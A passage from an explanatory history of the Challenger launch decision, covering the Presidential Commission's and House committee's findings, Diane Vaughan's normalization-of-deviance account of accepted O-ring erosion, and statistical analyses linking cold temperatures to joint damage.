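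The dates do not fit that explanation very well. Staff entered the closure on 23 January, eight days after the Level I review. The only earlier entry, from 18 December, recorded that Thiokol's request had arrived. Mulloy and Wear testified that the constraint still applied to Challenger's flight and that Mulloy had waived it for that flight too, but there was no record of a waiver when Challenger flew.

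The Commission concluded that NASA had no system that forced every level of management to consider launch constraints and waivers. It also criticised Marshall's managers for trying to resolve potentially serious problems internally instead of passing them on. General Donald Kutyna, one of its members, made this point to Mulloy by saying that he would at least mention it to the pilot if he had just spent two hours arguing with Boeing about whether an airliner's wing would fall off.

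### The flight rate

NASA had promised that the shuttle would make space flight routine and economical, which depended on flying often. One early plan called for a mission every week. By 1985 NASA had lowered its target to 24 flights a year, to be reached by 1990. It flew nine missions in 1985 and scheduled 15 for 1986. The Commission found that nine had already strained the system and that NASA would probably not have managed 15.

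A shortage of spare parts was one of the limits on the flight rate. NASA had planned to stock 50,000 items by the spring of 1986, enough to support 12 flights a year, but it had only 32,000. In October 1985 it cut $83.3 million from the $285.3 million that managers at Johnson said they needed for the orbiters' logistics. Technicians made up the shortage by taking parts from other orbiters. They obtained 45 of the roughly 300 parts required for Challenger's last flight this way. Horace Lamberth, the director of shuttle engineering at Kennedy, thought the shortage would have brought the programme to its knees in the spring of 1986.

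Crew training was also under strain. NASA had two simulators, which could train crews for at most 12 to 15 flights a year. Training came at the end of the planning process, so the frequent late changes to cargo and crew left less time for it. For example, NASA gave Congressman Bill Nelson a late seat on flight 61-C, and moved Gregory Jarvis, a payload specialist from Hughes, from that flight to Challenger three months before launch. The astronaut Henry Hartsfield said that without the accident, somebody would have had to delay a launch later in 1986 because the crew was not ready.

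At Kennedy, overtime reached almost 28 per cent in some departments, and many contract employees worked at least 72 hours a week. On 6 January 1986, liquid oxygen was lost in a serious incident less than five minutes before shuttle mission 61-C was due to lift off. Investigators named fatigue and shift work as major factors.

The schedule also affected what reviewers could know. The Level I review for Challenger took place while 61-C was still in orbit, so nobody could present what had gone wrong on that flight. Inspectors later found O-ring erosion in one of the boosters' field joints and major damage to the orbiter's brakes. Challenger was to make the first landing in Florida since brake trouble there the previous April, yet the manager responsible for the brakes first heard about the new damage the day before launch and didn't learn how bad it was until two days after the accident.

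All this is good evidence that NASA could not keep to its schedule, but weaker evidence that the schedule led anyone to launch on 28 January. The Commission was cautious on this point, writing that commitments to customers "may occasionally have obscured engineering concerns". Its bluntest finding about pressure was that Thiokol's managers had reversed their advice at Marshall's urging "to accommodate a major customer". A contractor might have felt that commercial motive at any flight rate. The sociologist Diane Vaughan later disputed that managers had knowingly traded safety for the schedule.

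The press had also reported rumours that someone outside NASA had pushed for the launch, perhaps so that the crew could speak to President Reagan during his State of the Union address. Everyone with a key role in the decision denied under oath that there had been any outside pressure. Investigators also questioned the people who would have arranged a live link with the address, and all of them said there was no such plan. NASA did not schedule broadcasts with a crew in the first 48 hours of a flight. The Commission concluded that NASA officials had made the decision on their own. This finding covers only attempts to influence the launch, not the longer-term expectations of the government, which had made the shuttle its main launcher in 1982.

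### The silent safety programme

After many hours of testimony, the Commission noticed that no witness had mentioned NASA's safety staff. Nobody had thought to invite a safety or reliability engineer to the teleconference with Thiokol, and the mission management team had no safety representative.

NASA had few safety staff to invite. The chief engineer at headquarters was responsible for safety, reliability and quality across the whole agency, with a staff of 20. One of them spent a quarter of their time on the shuttle and another a tenth. Elsewhere, safety staff often worked for the managers whose work they checked. Marshall's director of reliability and quality assurance reported to Kingsbury, who oversaw hardware development. After NASA declared the shuttle operational in 1982, it let several safety offices shrink or reorganised them, apparently because it expected routine flights to need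 less checking.

NASA also reduced the flow of information about problems. Until 1983, Level III had to tell Level II about trends and about all problems with flight-critical hardware. Then the safety director at Johnson proposed limiting the reports to hardware shared by several parts of the shuttle and to the connections between those parts. He later said he had wanted to streamline the system for routine operations. Marshall still compiled a monthly list of open problems, but it sent none of these lists to Aldrich's office in 1984 or 1985. The only copy sent to Johnson went to a flight control engineer.

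Nobody at NASA analysed the trend in O-ring damage. Inspectors had found only one case in a field joint during the first nine flights. By the Commission's count, more than half of the flights from the tenth to Challenger's had erosion or blow-by in a field joint. Wiley Bunn, the reliability director at Marshall, agreed that his staff had the data but had not assembled it properly. When it is assembled properly, he said, it "just jumps off the page at you". Many problem reports also still listed the joint as having a working backup, although NASA had withdrawn that classification in 1982.

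Moore, who was at the top, received incomplete information. In July 1985 Marshall told him about the damage on 51-B and said that checking the joint for leaks at a higher pressure would minimise or eliminate the erosion. Nobody told him that the higher pressure could blow holes in the protective putty, giving hot gas a path to the O-rings, or that technicians had already used that pressure on four nozzle joints, all of which had then eroded. The Commission did not think anyone had deliberately deceived him.

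### What the Commission recommended

The Commission's recommendations on safety, communication and reviews, several of which NASA's *Implementation of the Recommendations* reprints with the agency's responses, included the following:

- NASA should set up an Office of Safety, Reliability and Quality Assurance under an associate administrator who reports directly to the Administrator, the head of the agency. The office should have authority throughout NASA, enough staff, and independence from the programmes it oversees.
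- A new safety panel, reporting to the shuttle programme manager, should cover launch commit criteria, flight readiness and risk. It should include astronauts and people from mission operations and the safety organisation.
- NASA should end the "management isolation" at Marshall, by changing the people, the organisation or the way it trained them.
- It should adopt a policy on who may impose and remove launch constraints.
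- It should record flight readiness reviews and meetings of the mission management team.
- The crew's commander, or a representative, should attend the flight readiness review and take part in accepting the vehicle.
- NASA should set a flight rate that its resources can support.

NASA created the safety office and appointed George Rodney, from the aerospace company Martin Marietta, to run it. It abolished the chief engineer's office and transferred the relevant staff and duties to Rodney, though the Columbia accident in 2003 led to questions about how independent the new arrangement was. NASA now projected a maximum of 14 flights a year, which it expected to reach by 1994 with a replacement for Challenger.

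### The House committee's disagreement

The main official challenge to this account is the House Committee on Science and Technology's *Investigation of the Challenger Accident*, published in October 1986. The committee held ten hearings of its own and had access to the Commission's full database. It agreed with the Commission about the cause of the accident and that Marshall should have told senior managers about the teleconference. It also called NASA's safety programmes "grossly inadequate".

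But the committee concluded that the underlying problem was years of poor technical decisions by senior people at NASA and its contractors, not poor communication. In its view, managers at every level had plenty of information about the joint but failed to grasp how serious its problems were. "No one suggested grounding the fleet," the committee wrote, and NASA kept flying while it worked through a 27-month programme of fixes.

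Ebeling, the Thiokol manager who warned about the cold on 27 January, had told colleagues late in 1985 that the company should stop shipping motors until it had fixed the joint. When the Commission asked whether he had voiced this concern, he answered, "Unfortunately, not to the right people." His case supports the Commission's view that information was blocked, since a proposal that would have stopped the shuttle never reached anyone who could act on it.

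The House Committee on Science and Technology also saw a different fault in NASA's communications. Managers had trouble picking out the important parts of what they received because there was so much material and so little indication of what mattered. Senior officials relied on subordinates to interpret technical data, so what they received was "filtered". But the committee found no evidence that middle managers had suppressed anything they themselves thought significant. The single chart from February 1985 fits this description. Whoever shortened the analysis may have thought Level I needed only the conclusion. If so, a rule requiring serious problems to be reported would not have helped much, because they did not consider this one serious.

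The committee was more definite than the Commission about the schedule. It found that the drive for 24 flights a year had "directly contributed to unsafe launch operations" and accepted that Congress and the White House shared responsibility. It also noted that NASA's contracts rewarded controlling costs and meeting schedules more than safety.

The committee also disagreed with the Commission about the ice. It thought Rockwell had properly conveyed that it could not predict where the ice would go. But it faulted NASA for not demanding definite statements of readiness, and recommended that each main contractor make one just before launch. It also wanted the programme manager to understand and accept the reasons for any waiver of a launch constraint.

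### Would informed managers have waited?

The House Committee on Science and Technology found no evidence that the outcome would have been different if Aldrich and Moore had known about the previous night's events. The Commission took the opposite view, but more tentatively in its formal findings than in its opening statement. In the findings, it wrote only that if the readiness process had clearly reflected the views of most of Thiokol's engineers, "it seems likely" that the launch "might not have occurred when it did".

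Thomas, Lucas and Hardy all testified that fuller information would have changed their position, but by then seven people had died and it would have been hard to say anything else. Hardy had also refused, during the teleconference, to recommend launching over Thiokol's objection. That is better evidence because nobody yet knew the outcome, and it suggests that a contractor could stop a launch by continuing to object.

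By the time Reinartz and Mulloy telephoned Aldrich, however, Thiokol had withdrawn its objection. If they had told him about the dispute, he would have heard that the contractor had reconsidered and now recommended launching, and that Marshall's engineers agreed. Lucas heard much the same and did not object. Aldrich might have asked harder questions, particularly if he had also learned that McDonald was still arguing against the launch. But Reinartz and Mulloy could not have told him that almost all of Thiokol's engineers remained opposed, because Thiokol's managers had not told them.

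Rockwell's concern about the ice did reach Aldrich, and he went ahead with the launch after deciding that his own engineers had answered it. This is the closest case to a test of whether hearing a contractor's doubts would have led a senior manager to stop the launch. The comparison is imperfect because Rockwell hedged, while Thiokol had at first named a temperature.

Headquarters also knew more about the O-rings than the Commission's opening statement implies. Moore had heard about the damage on 51-B. On 19 August 1985, managers from Thiokol and Marshall briefed headquarters on every earlier case of erosion and said it was safe to keep flying if the joints passed certain checks. NASA launched five more missions before Challenger. The Commission found that the briefing was detailed enough to require corrective action before the next flight, which is hard to reconcile with attributing the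 launch decision to ignorance. Even the launch constraint might not have alarmed Moore, because it arose from a problem with a nozzle joint, which Marshall believed it could fix, and Challenger's leak was in a field joint.

Neither Moore nor Aldrich knew that Thiokol's engineers thought cold made the O-rings more dangerous. They might well have stopped the launch if someone had clearly warned them of this and told them that the engineers still opposed launching. But Thiokol's managers would have had to report their own engineers' dissent, and Marshall would have had to call Aldrich.

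## Vaughan's view: damage accepted step by step

The sociologist Diane Vaughan took up the Challenger case because she thought it was an example of misconduct. She recalled in Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* that the Presidential Commission's report made it look as if NASA had "amoral, calculating managers who threw caution to the wind". Then she read the documents behind the report and checked the three most controversial apparent rule violations against NASA's procedures. *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, a review of her work by the safety consultancy Aerossurance, quotes her conclusion that all three were "completely in accordance with NASA rules". For instance, members of the Commission had treated waivers as reckless, but NASA had a formal process for granting them.

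In *The Challenger Launch Decision*, first published in 1996, Vaughan argued that managers had followed the rules, not knowingly broken them to keep to a schedule. In her account, they belonged to a group that had come to regard O-ring damage as acceptable, a process she called the normalization of deviance. In *System Effects, Failure, and Repair*, Vaughan (2024) explained that by "normalized" she means that engineers at Thiokol and NASA took evidence that the booster was not performing as predicted and reinterpreted it as acceptable in their official analyses. Her argument depends on the order of events, so an account of it has to start before the shuttle flew.

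### The joint before the first flight

The joint's designers did not expect hot gas to touch the O-rings. The first sign of trouble came in 1977, when Thiokol filled a motor case with water at about one and a half times the pressure of a burning motor. The joint opened by as much as 0.052 inches, and the rings leaked. Thiokol's engineers attributed the leaks to repeated testing, because the same rings had gone through 20 cycles of pressure and release and leaked only in the last few. They concluded that careful assembly, with thin metal shims to tighten the fit, would be enough.

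Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, disagreed and recommended a redesign. In a January 1979 memo, he and his branch chief, John Miller, called Thiokol's position on the joint "completely unacceptable" and warned that the backup ring could come away from its sealing surface. They addressed the memo to the chief engineer, with a copy to Hardy, who then managed the boosters. The Presidential Commission found no reply from the chief engineer. Ray also visited two O-ring manufacturers, who told him that the gap was wider than any they had experience with.

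Marshall's managers sided with Thiokol. Dunar and Waring, in *The Challenger Accident* (1999), a chapter of their history of the Marshall centre, attribute this mainly to the full-scale test firings, seven of which ran without a leak before the first flight. Managers also believed that Thiokol knew more about solid rockets than they did. Ben Powers, the Marshall specialist who would worry about the cold in 1986, recalled that after managers turned the engineers down "over and over", the engineers accepted that the joint would not change and tried to do their best with it.

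In 1980 a committee reviewing whether the shuttle was fit to fly asked for more full-scale tests, including firings at 40 to 90 degrees. NASA replied that the tests already done or planned were sufficient. That November it classified the joint as 1R. The R stood for redundant, meaning that if one ring failed, the other should hold. But the engineers who wrote the entry conceded that they could not verify that the second ring would hold once the motor passed about 40 per cent of its maximum pressure.

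### Erosion and a stricter grade, 1981 to 1983

On the second flight, in November 1981, hot gas burned 0.053 inches into a primary ring about a quarter of an inch thick. This was the deepest erosion inspectors found in a field joint before the accident. Engineers traced the damage to a pencil-wide hole in the putty. They blamed warm, humid conditions during assembly for making the putty tacky, and decided to refrigerate it. The rings came back undamaged from the next flight, which suggested they were right. Marshall notified headquarters of the erosion but did not bring it up at the Level I readiness review for that flight.

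In Vaughan's view, the critical decision came when engineers who had expected no damage found some and accepted it. Later decisions relied on their analysis. Still, what they did seems largely reasonable for the time, because they had a plausible cause, a remedy and a clean flight.

High-pressure tests in 1982 convinced Marshall's management that Ray and Miller had been right about the backup ring, and in December it tightened the joint's criticality rating by removing the R. NASA required systems of this kind to survive a single failure, so the joint now needed a waiver. Michael Weeks signed it at headquarters on 28 March 1983, a week before the sixth flight. To justify keeping the design, the engineers cited eight test firings and five flights without leaks, and the Air Force's Titan III rocket, which used a single O-ring in a similar joint. But the Titan's designers had fitted its insulation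 tightly across the joint so that the ring would not take the brunt of the pressure.

The stricter grade changed few minds. Weeks told the Commission that people in the programme had thought of the booster as "probably one of the least worrisome things we had". Howard McIntosh, the Thiokol engineer who wrote the case for flying with one dependable ring, said he had thought the joint still had its earlier grade, 1R.

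### A permitted amount of erosion, 1984

Meanwhile, the putty's manufacturer had stopped making it. The replacement was harder to pack and could block the gas used in leak checks, which might hide a faulty ring. Engineers therefore raised the test pressure from 50 pounds per square inch to 100 and then to 200. The higher pressure made more holes in the putty, through which hot gas could reach the rings. Nozzle joints had some O-ring trouble on 12 per cent of flights when tested at the lowest pressure and on 88 per cent when tested at the highest.

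After the tenth shuttle flight, 41-B, in February 1984, inspectors found a charred patch up to 0.05 inches deep on a field joint's primary O-ring. This time the engineers justified flying again with a calculation. Thiokol estimated that a jet of gas could burn away at most 0.090 inches of a ring. In the laboratory, a ring with 0.095 inches missing had still sealed at 3,000 pounds per square inch, which left a margin of about 5 per cent. On that basis, the Level I review agreed to fly the next mission "accepting the possibility of some O-ring erosion".

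Dunar and Waring see this as the point when Marshall replaced a standard of no erosion with one of acceptable erosion. Mulloy admitted that the joint "wasn't performing to the standards that we set for ourselves", but he saw erosion as a different problem from a leak. Keith Coates, a Marshall engineer, complained that Thiokol had not addressed how well an eroded ring would seal, and called its plans for fixing the problem "very weak". In April Hans Mark, NASA's deputy administrator, ordered a formal review of how the joints sealed. He left the agency that spring, headquarters stopped pressing for a response, and the final one came in August 1985.

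By the autumn of 1984 Marshall was dismissing heat damage on flight 41-D as "typical of O-ring erosion seen on previous flights".

### Damage to the backup ring, 1985

The damage on flight 51-C in January 1985 was partly new. Until then, jets of gas had burned rings that were already sealed, but on this flight gas flowed around rings that had not yet sealed and burned them. Boisjoly described this as a race between the erosion and the seal. Heat also reached a secondary ring for the first time.

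Thiokol's engineers told Marshall that cold had made the O-ring damage more likely, but that the flight had followed the worst temperature change in Florida's history. They said the erosion was within past experience, and even took the heat on the secondary ring as good news because it showed the backup was working. They called the condition undesirable but acceptable.

On flight 51-B in April, gas burned through the primary ring of a nozzle joint and into the secondary, far exceeding Thiokol's predictions. Technicians opened the joint on 25 June. By 2 July engineers were ready to explain at Level I that the primary ring had never sealed, and that the leak check had missed this because its pressure, only 100 pounds per square inch, was too low to push gas past the putty. They would use 200 in future checks. Results from Thiokol's new computer model, ORING, also indicated that gas was unlikely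 to burn through a sealed primary ring, or to get past one and melt through the secondary. But as Dunar and Waring point out, all the model's data came from flights and tests without a catastrophic failure, so its results were bound to show no proof of a hazard.

Sally Ride later asked Mulloy why anyone had kept trusting the analysis for the field joints when it had been so wrong about the nozzle joint. He replied that technicians already checked the field joints at the higher pressure. His answer was coherent, but it relied on an explanation that engineers had reached within a week of opening the nozzle joint. In a 1988 interview, Mulloy said that if engineers had made one fatal error of judgement, it was accepting the damage on 51-B.

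Flights continued while Thiokol looked for a better design. By the end of August it had identified 63 possible changes, 43 of them for the field joint, but its task force had only five full-time engineers in a company of 2,500. According to Dunar and Waring, Mulloy told the Level I review on 18 November that flight 61-A, on which gas had passed the primary ring in two field joints, was "within previously accepted experience". The Commission found no mention of the damage at that review. Mulloy reported no anomalies after the next flight, which had erosion in both nozzle joints.

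### How accepted damage became the standard

Each time inspectors found damage that the design did not allow, engineers looked for a cause and calculated how much more damage a ring could take. The readiness reviews accepted that margin, and the accepted damage became the baseline for the next inspection. Engineers then compared new damage with that baseline instead of with the original expectation that gas would not reach the rings. Mulloy later said that erosion was "no longer considered an anomaly" that had to be resolved before the next flight.

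In her chapter for NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006), Vaughan explains why the people involved did not find this alarming. Some signals were mixed, as when a clean third flight followed the damage on the second. Others were weak because the circumstances seemed unlikely to recur; the clearest example is the cold before flight 51-C. By late 1985 the signals had become routine, and engineers took the repeated pattern to mean that the joint was behaving as predicted. The shuttle also returned from every mission with anomalies on many other parts, so the O-rings stood out less than they do to someone reading only about them.

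### The culture of production and structural secrecy

Vaughan's account also relies on what she calls the culture of production, because she does not think these habits would have been enough on their own. During Apollo, NASA had relied on the judgement of engineers who worked closely with the hardware. To win approval for the shuttle, NASA's leaders promised Congress that it would nearly pay for itself by carrying cargo. The programme's survival then depended on how often the shuttle flew. Many engineers now spent their time at desks, coordinating contractors and processing the paperwork for each launch.

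On this view, people regarded deadlines and budgets as part of doing the job properly, and did not feel they were trading away safety. Vaughan points out that NASA stopped flying to fix problems that everyone recognised as dangerous, such as a cracked fuel duct in a main engine. But it did not make time to thoroughly study an ambiguous problem that the shuttle seemed able to withstand. She can therefore accept most of the Commission's evidence about schedule pressure and still deny that anyone knowingly gambled with the crew's lives.

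Thiokol also had financial reasons to accept the damage. In an earlier article, which Dunar and Waring quote, Vaughan calculated that the company could earn up to 14 per cent of its contract's value for saving money and delivering on time, but at most 1 per cent for its safety record. Thiokol was also paying for the joint's redesign with its own money. To get extra funds from NASA, it would have had to submit a change request and so admit that its design had failed.

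Her third element, structural secrecy, is the way an organization's structure can conceal how serious a problem is even if nobody is hiding anything. Senior officials depended on the booster group for their analysis, and the group sent up its conclusion that the risk was acceptable. The readiness reviews should have exposed weak reasoning, since reviewers from other specialities were there to attack it. But Vaughan noticed that each time reviewers found a technical problem, the group fixed it before moving up a level. The case for launch therefore had more supporting data at the next review, which strengthened the original judgement that the risk was acceptable.

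### Vaughan, the Commission and the Marshall history

The Commission had described much of the same sequence. It found that NASA and Thiokol had accepted increasing risk "apparently because they 'got away with it last time'", and it quoted one of its members, the physicist Richard Feynman, who called this "a kind of Russian roulette". Vaughan objects to the comparison because someone who plays Russian roulette knows the gun is loaded, whereas the engineers had concluded from tests and calculations that it was safe to fly.

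The disagreement affects what one would change. In the same NASA (2006) volume, Vaughan criticises the Commission for attributing what it called a communication failure to individual middle managers and inadequate rules. The Commission based its recommendations on that diagnosis and did not name as causes NASA's culture or the White House and congressional decisions that had left the agency short of money. If she is right, even if NASA had replaced every booster manager at Marshall, the new managers would have inherited the same files, margins and reasons to keep flying.

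Dunar and Waring reach a similar view from Marshall's side. They think the "bad communication" thesis oversimplifies events because the Commission dismissed what Marshall's people said and interpreted earlier events with hindsight. On their account, managers had studied the joint, concluded that it was not hazardous and reported that conclusion to their superiors. When managers left out bad news, it was because they were confident, not because they were conspiring to hide a danger. But the two historians strongly criticize the engineering, saying that this confidence rested on weak analysis.

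NASA published their book, which relies partly on interviews with managers who had good reason to remember being sincere. But some of the evidence predates the accident. Marshall's weekly notes from the late 1970s contain many reports that a test had met all its objectives and that no joint had leaked.

Two facts fit poorly with Vaughan's view. Dunar and Waring report that Marshall evidently had Thiokol delete from its August 1985 headquarters briefing the conclusion that low temperatures aggravated the sealing problem. Marshall's managers doubted this because O-rings had also eroded on warm flights, but the deletion denied headquarters the chance to disagree with them. Mulloy also failed to report the launch constraint to Level II, as a work group that always followed the rules would have done. But neither fact shows that anyone believed the joint would fail.

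### The engineers who objected

Boisjoly saw the pattern while it was happening. On 31 July 1985 he wrote to Lund that Thiokol had "mistakenly accepted" a policy of flying without fear of failure while it looked for a solution. He warned that if the damage seen on 51-B occurred in a field joint, it was a "jump ball" whether the joint would hold, and the result could be loss of life.

He and McDonald both thought that particular people made a wrong choice the night before the launch, after hearing a clear warning, and that NASA's history did not excuse it. Both testified that NASA had reversed the usual review by making Thiokol prove that the motor was unsafe, and McDonald said, "I felt that was pressure." His later book, *Truth, Lies, and O-Rings*, describes untruthful behaviour by some people at NASA and Thiokol after the accident. Chris Kraft, a former director of the Johnson centre, was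 angrier about the earlier flights. He told Dunar and Waring that it was "a cardinal sin" to keep flying after gas had burned the main ring and scorched the backup.

Their best argument is that 27 January was different. The forecast was colder than for any earlier launch, so precedent was a much weaker guide for managers. The engineers who knew the joint best had recommended waiting, and four managers reversed that recommendation without any new data.

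Vaughan can answer part of this. Thiokol had never before recommended against a launch. As late as mid-January 1986, its task force had briefed Marshall on the O-rings without suggesting that the joint was too dangerous to fly. The engineers therefore had one evening to overturn a case their own company had been making for years. Vaughan argues that everyone then followed the usual rules, which called for quantitative evidence and respect for the chain of command, in a situation those rules did not fit. She adds that while Thiokol's line was silent, many people at the other two sites supported its engineers and were preparing to cancel the launch, but the engineers in Utah did not know this.

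Vaughan's account largely explains why the managers demanded so much proof and why the engineers stopped talking, but it does not show that the managers had no choice. Lund had the same data and the same five years of history when he recommended against launching earlier that evening. One can accept Vaughan's summary that mistakes are "socially organized and systematically produced" and still hold the people who made this one responsible.

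### Experiments on near misses

A single history cannot show how much of this was peculiar to NASA. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), the decision researchers Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley studied the narrower question of how people judge a risky decision that turned out well only by luck. Participants, who included students and NASA staff, read about a fictional manager of an unmanned space mission who, short of time, had left a possible design flaw uninvestigated. In one version the mission succeeded, in another the flaw caused trouble but luck saved the mission, and in a third the mission failed. The manager made the same decisions in all three. Participants rated him about as well after the lucky escape as after the plain success, and worse after the failure.

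Dillon and Tinsley also had people operate a simulated Mars rover and decide whether to drive on in bad weather, given a stated risk of damage. Those who knew the rover had survived such weather before were more willing to drive on.

The participants had no launch schedule to keep and no years of shared analysis to defend, so people seem inclined to count a near miss as a success even without NASA's culture. That supports one part of Vaughan's account, but the experiments did not test the rest, in which a group of specialists gradually rewrites an engineering standard.

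### What counts as normalization of deviance

The term "normalization of deviance" stops being useful if it covers every accepted risk. On Vaughan's account of the O-rings, a result has to depart from an earlier expectation, ideally a written one. The group has to examine the departure, accept it through its normal procedures, and then use what it accepted as the standard for the next case, arguing partly from the lack of harm so far.

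A shuttle part without a backup is not an example of the process Vaughan describes if the designers knew about the risk from the start and everything has gone as they expected. A manager who knowingly breaks a rule and conceals it is not an example either; Vaughan looked for that kind of misconduct and did not find it. The erosion of 1981 is a borderline case. Vaughan dates the process from it, but a reviewer at the time could hardly have told it apart from ordinary troubleshooting, because the engineers thought they had fixed the problem. By March 1984 they expected more erosion and had set a limit on how much they would allow.

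A group is hardest to judge when it relaxes a limit because it has learned something. Thiokol's later tests showed that a ring could seal with 0.125 inches missing, up from 0.095. This was real evidence of how much damage a ring could survive, but it didn't show how much damage the next flight would cause. A reviewer can test such a group by asking, before the next result comes in, what finding would make it stop. When Thiokol's engineers opened the joint from flight 51-B, the erosion was more than twice as deep as the maximum they had predicted. They found a new explanation, and the shuttle flew again the following month.

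## The view that the evidence was misread

Vaughan explains why people at NASA and Thiokol kept accepting O-ring damage. Statisticians argue more narrowly that damage was more common on cold flights and that nobody put together the existing records that would have shown this. By January 1986 inspectors had examined the boosters from 23 of the 24 shuttle flights. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident concluded that a careful analysis of the flight history would have linked the damage to low temperature, and that neither NASA nor Thiokol had done one.

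### The flights that came back clean

Inspectors had found erosion or blow-by in the field joints of seven flights. At lift-off, the joints on those flights were at 53, 57, 58, 63, 70, 70 and 75 degrees Fahrenheit. The flights at 53 and 75 degrees each had two damaged joints, and the others had one. Anyone looking only at these seven flights would probably conclude that temperature made no difference.

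But the seven flights cannot show how often a cold launch led to damage, because they exclude every launch without damage. Edward Tufte's *Visual and Statistical Thinking* (1997) later listed all 24 flights in order of temperature. One flight's boosters sank before anyone could inspect them. The other 23 flights divide as follows.

| Joint temperature at launch (°F) | Flights with field-joint damage | Flights without |
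|---|---|---|
| 53–63 | 4 | 0 |
| 66–69 | 0 | 6 |
| 70–75 | 3 | 5 |
| 76–81 | 0 | 5 |

The Commission made the same comparison. All four flights at 63 degrees or below had damage, compared with three of the 20 at 66 or above (three of 19 would be more accurate, because the 20 include the flight with the lost boosters). The Commission concluded that damage was almost certain if the joint was colder than 65 degrees.

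Chance is not a good explanation, even though four flights is a small number. If temperature had no effect, the probability that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones is about 1 in 250.

A better objection is that all four cold flights took place in 1984 or later, when damage was becoming more common for other reasons, such as the higher leak-check pressure. But the pattern also remains among the 15 flights from February 1984 onwards. The four coldest all had damage, compared with two of the 11 warmer ones.

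### Estimating the risk at 31 degrees

The statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley estimated the size of the effect in *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* (1989). They used logistic regression, a standard method for analyzing yes-or-no outcomes, to estimate how the probability of damage to a primary O-ring changed with temperature. Each shuttle had six field joints with one primary ring each, so the 23 flights provide data on 138 rings, nine of them damaged.

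The method works with odds, which are the probability that a ring is damaged divided by the probability that it is not. Simonoff (1999), in *The Flight of the Space Shuttle Challenger*, a set of teaching notes, gives the fitted equation for these flights. If *p* is the probability of damage to a ring and *T* is the temperature in degrees Fahrenheit, then

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = 5.085 − 0.1156 × *T*

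Each additional degree therefore reduces the odds of damage by about 11 per cent. Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley took 31 degrees as the temperature of Challenger's launch. At *T* = 31 the right-hand side comes to 1.50, which means odds of about 4.5 to 1, or a probability of 82 per cent. The table gives the results for this and two higher temperatures, with 95 per cent confidence intervals from the same fit.

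| Temperature (°F) | Probability of damage to each ring | 95% confidence interval | Expected number of damaged rings out of six |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 | 82% | 16–99% | 4.9 |
| 53 | 26% | 9–56% | 1.6 |
| 60 | 14% | 7–26% | 0.8 |

A damaged ring destroys the shuttle only if hot gas gets past the primary ring and then the secondary one. Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley estimated the probability of each step and combined them. At 31 degrees, they put the probability of a catastrophic failure in at least one of the six field joints at 13 per cent or more. Waiting until it was 60 degrees would have reduced it to about 2 per cent. Spread evenly over the six joints, 13 per cent is about 2.3 per cent per joint, so even on this estimate most of the damaged joints would have held.

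The estimate for the later steps rests on very little evidence. The statisticians had to estimate how often the secondary ring, the backup, would fail from a record that contained no such failures. In one tally of inspected joints, NASA found soot behind the primary ring in two of 171 field joints and no eroded secondary ring in any of them.

### How far the data can be stretched

No shuttle had flown with its joints colder than 53 degrees, so a prediction for 31 degrees goes 22 degrees beyond the data, which is why the confidence interval is so wide. At the interval's lower end, 16 per cent, a ring would have been about as likely to be damaged as on a launch in the high fifties. Even this interval is valid only if the equation still holds below 53 degrees. Other curves could fit the 23 flights about as well and predict very different risks at 31 degrees.

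The result also depends heavily on a few flights. Simonoff repeated the calculation without the 75-degree flight, 61-A, on which two rings let gas past although the equation put each ring's probability of damage below 3 per cent. The estimate for 31 degrees rose from 82 to 96 per cent. He points out that this flight, unlike the other six, had blow-by but no erosion. But Thiokol's engineers feared blow-by most, which is a good reason to keep the flight in.

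The joint that failed was probably much colder than 31 degrees. According to the House Committee on Science and Technology, Thiokol calculated after the accident that it had been at 16 degrees. Liquid hydrogen in the external tank had drawn heat from the joint through a strut connecting the booster to the tank. Nobody had allowed for this in the discussion the night before. At 16 degrees, the joint would have been 37 degrees colder than any in the flight record.

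The behavior of rubber makes the direction of the curve more believable than its exact height. Robison, Boisjoly and colleagues (2002) describe a test that Arnold Thompson of Thiokol ran early in 1985. He put an O-ring in a groove between two metal plates, squeezed it by 0.040 inches, brought everything to the same temperature, and then pulled the plates 0.030 inches apart. At 100 degrees, the ring stayed in contact with both plates. At 75 degrees it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50 degrees for more than ten minutes. Because a booster joint opened in a fraction of a second, the test taken literally implied that the rings would fail even on a warm day. They hadn't, presumably because gas pressure helped push them into place. The test still gave a physical reason to expect the rings to seal less well in colder launches.

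Feynman, the physicist on the Commission, made the same point at a public hearing. He squeezed a piece of O-ring in a clamp, left it in a glass of ice water, and showed that it did not spring back for several seconds after he released it. Tufte notes that the demonstration lacked a comparison with a ring at room temperature. Feynman knew that, and told the hearing the same afternoon that "this is not the way to do such experiments".

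### Tufte's criticism of the engineers' charts

Tufte, who taught statistics and information design at Yale, thinks Thiokol's engineers were right about the danger but failed to show it. He counted 13 charts that they had faxed to NASA and found that none showed damage against temperature for all the flights.

One chart detailed the damage on earlier flights but gave no temperatures. Another listed only the two flights with blow-by in a field joint, 51-C and 61-A. A third was titled as a history of O-ring temperatures, but four of its entries were for motors that Thiokol had fired on test stands in Utah. Its other entries were the same two flights, at 53 and 75 degrees, and the forecast for Challenger. The engineers had left out the temperatures of 22 of the 24 earlier flights.

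This selection made their case easy to attack. With two flights to compare, one cold and one warm, anyone could say that blow-by happened at both ends of the temperature range. Tufte thinks the two differed in severity, because 51-C also had erosion and heat had reached its backup rings. He gave each flight a damage score weighted by severity, and 51-C scored 11 while 61-A scored 4. He also thinks 53 degrees was a poor limit, since it was the temperature of the most heavily damaged flight.

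Tufte's own graph plots the scores of all the flights against temperature and extends the scale down to the forecast of 26 to 29 degrees. Every launch below 66 degrees has a score above zero, and a wide empty space separates the coldest of them from the forecast. Tufte calculated that 29 degrees was 5.7 standard deviations from the average launch temperature. If the engineers had shown such a graph, he argues, "no one would have dared to risk the Challenger in such cold weather".

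Tufte also corrected a story that statistics teachers like to tell, in which the engineers had the full data but plotted only the seven damaged flights, which hid the effect of temperature. The Commission's report contains such a graph, but Tufte found that two Commission staff members drew it after the accident to illustrate the faulty reasoning. (Simonoff credits it to two Thiokol employees but agrees that they produced it later.) The comparison people actually made that night covered only two flights.

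### The engineers' reply

Robison and colleagues replied to Tufte in the journal *Science and Engineering Ethics*. One of them, Boisjoly, had presented the case against launching, so the article is both a first-hand account of what the engineers knew and a defence of one of its authors.

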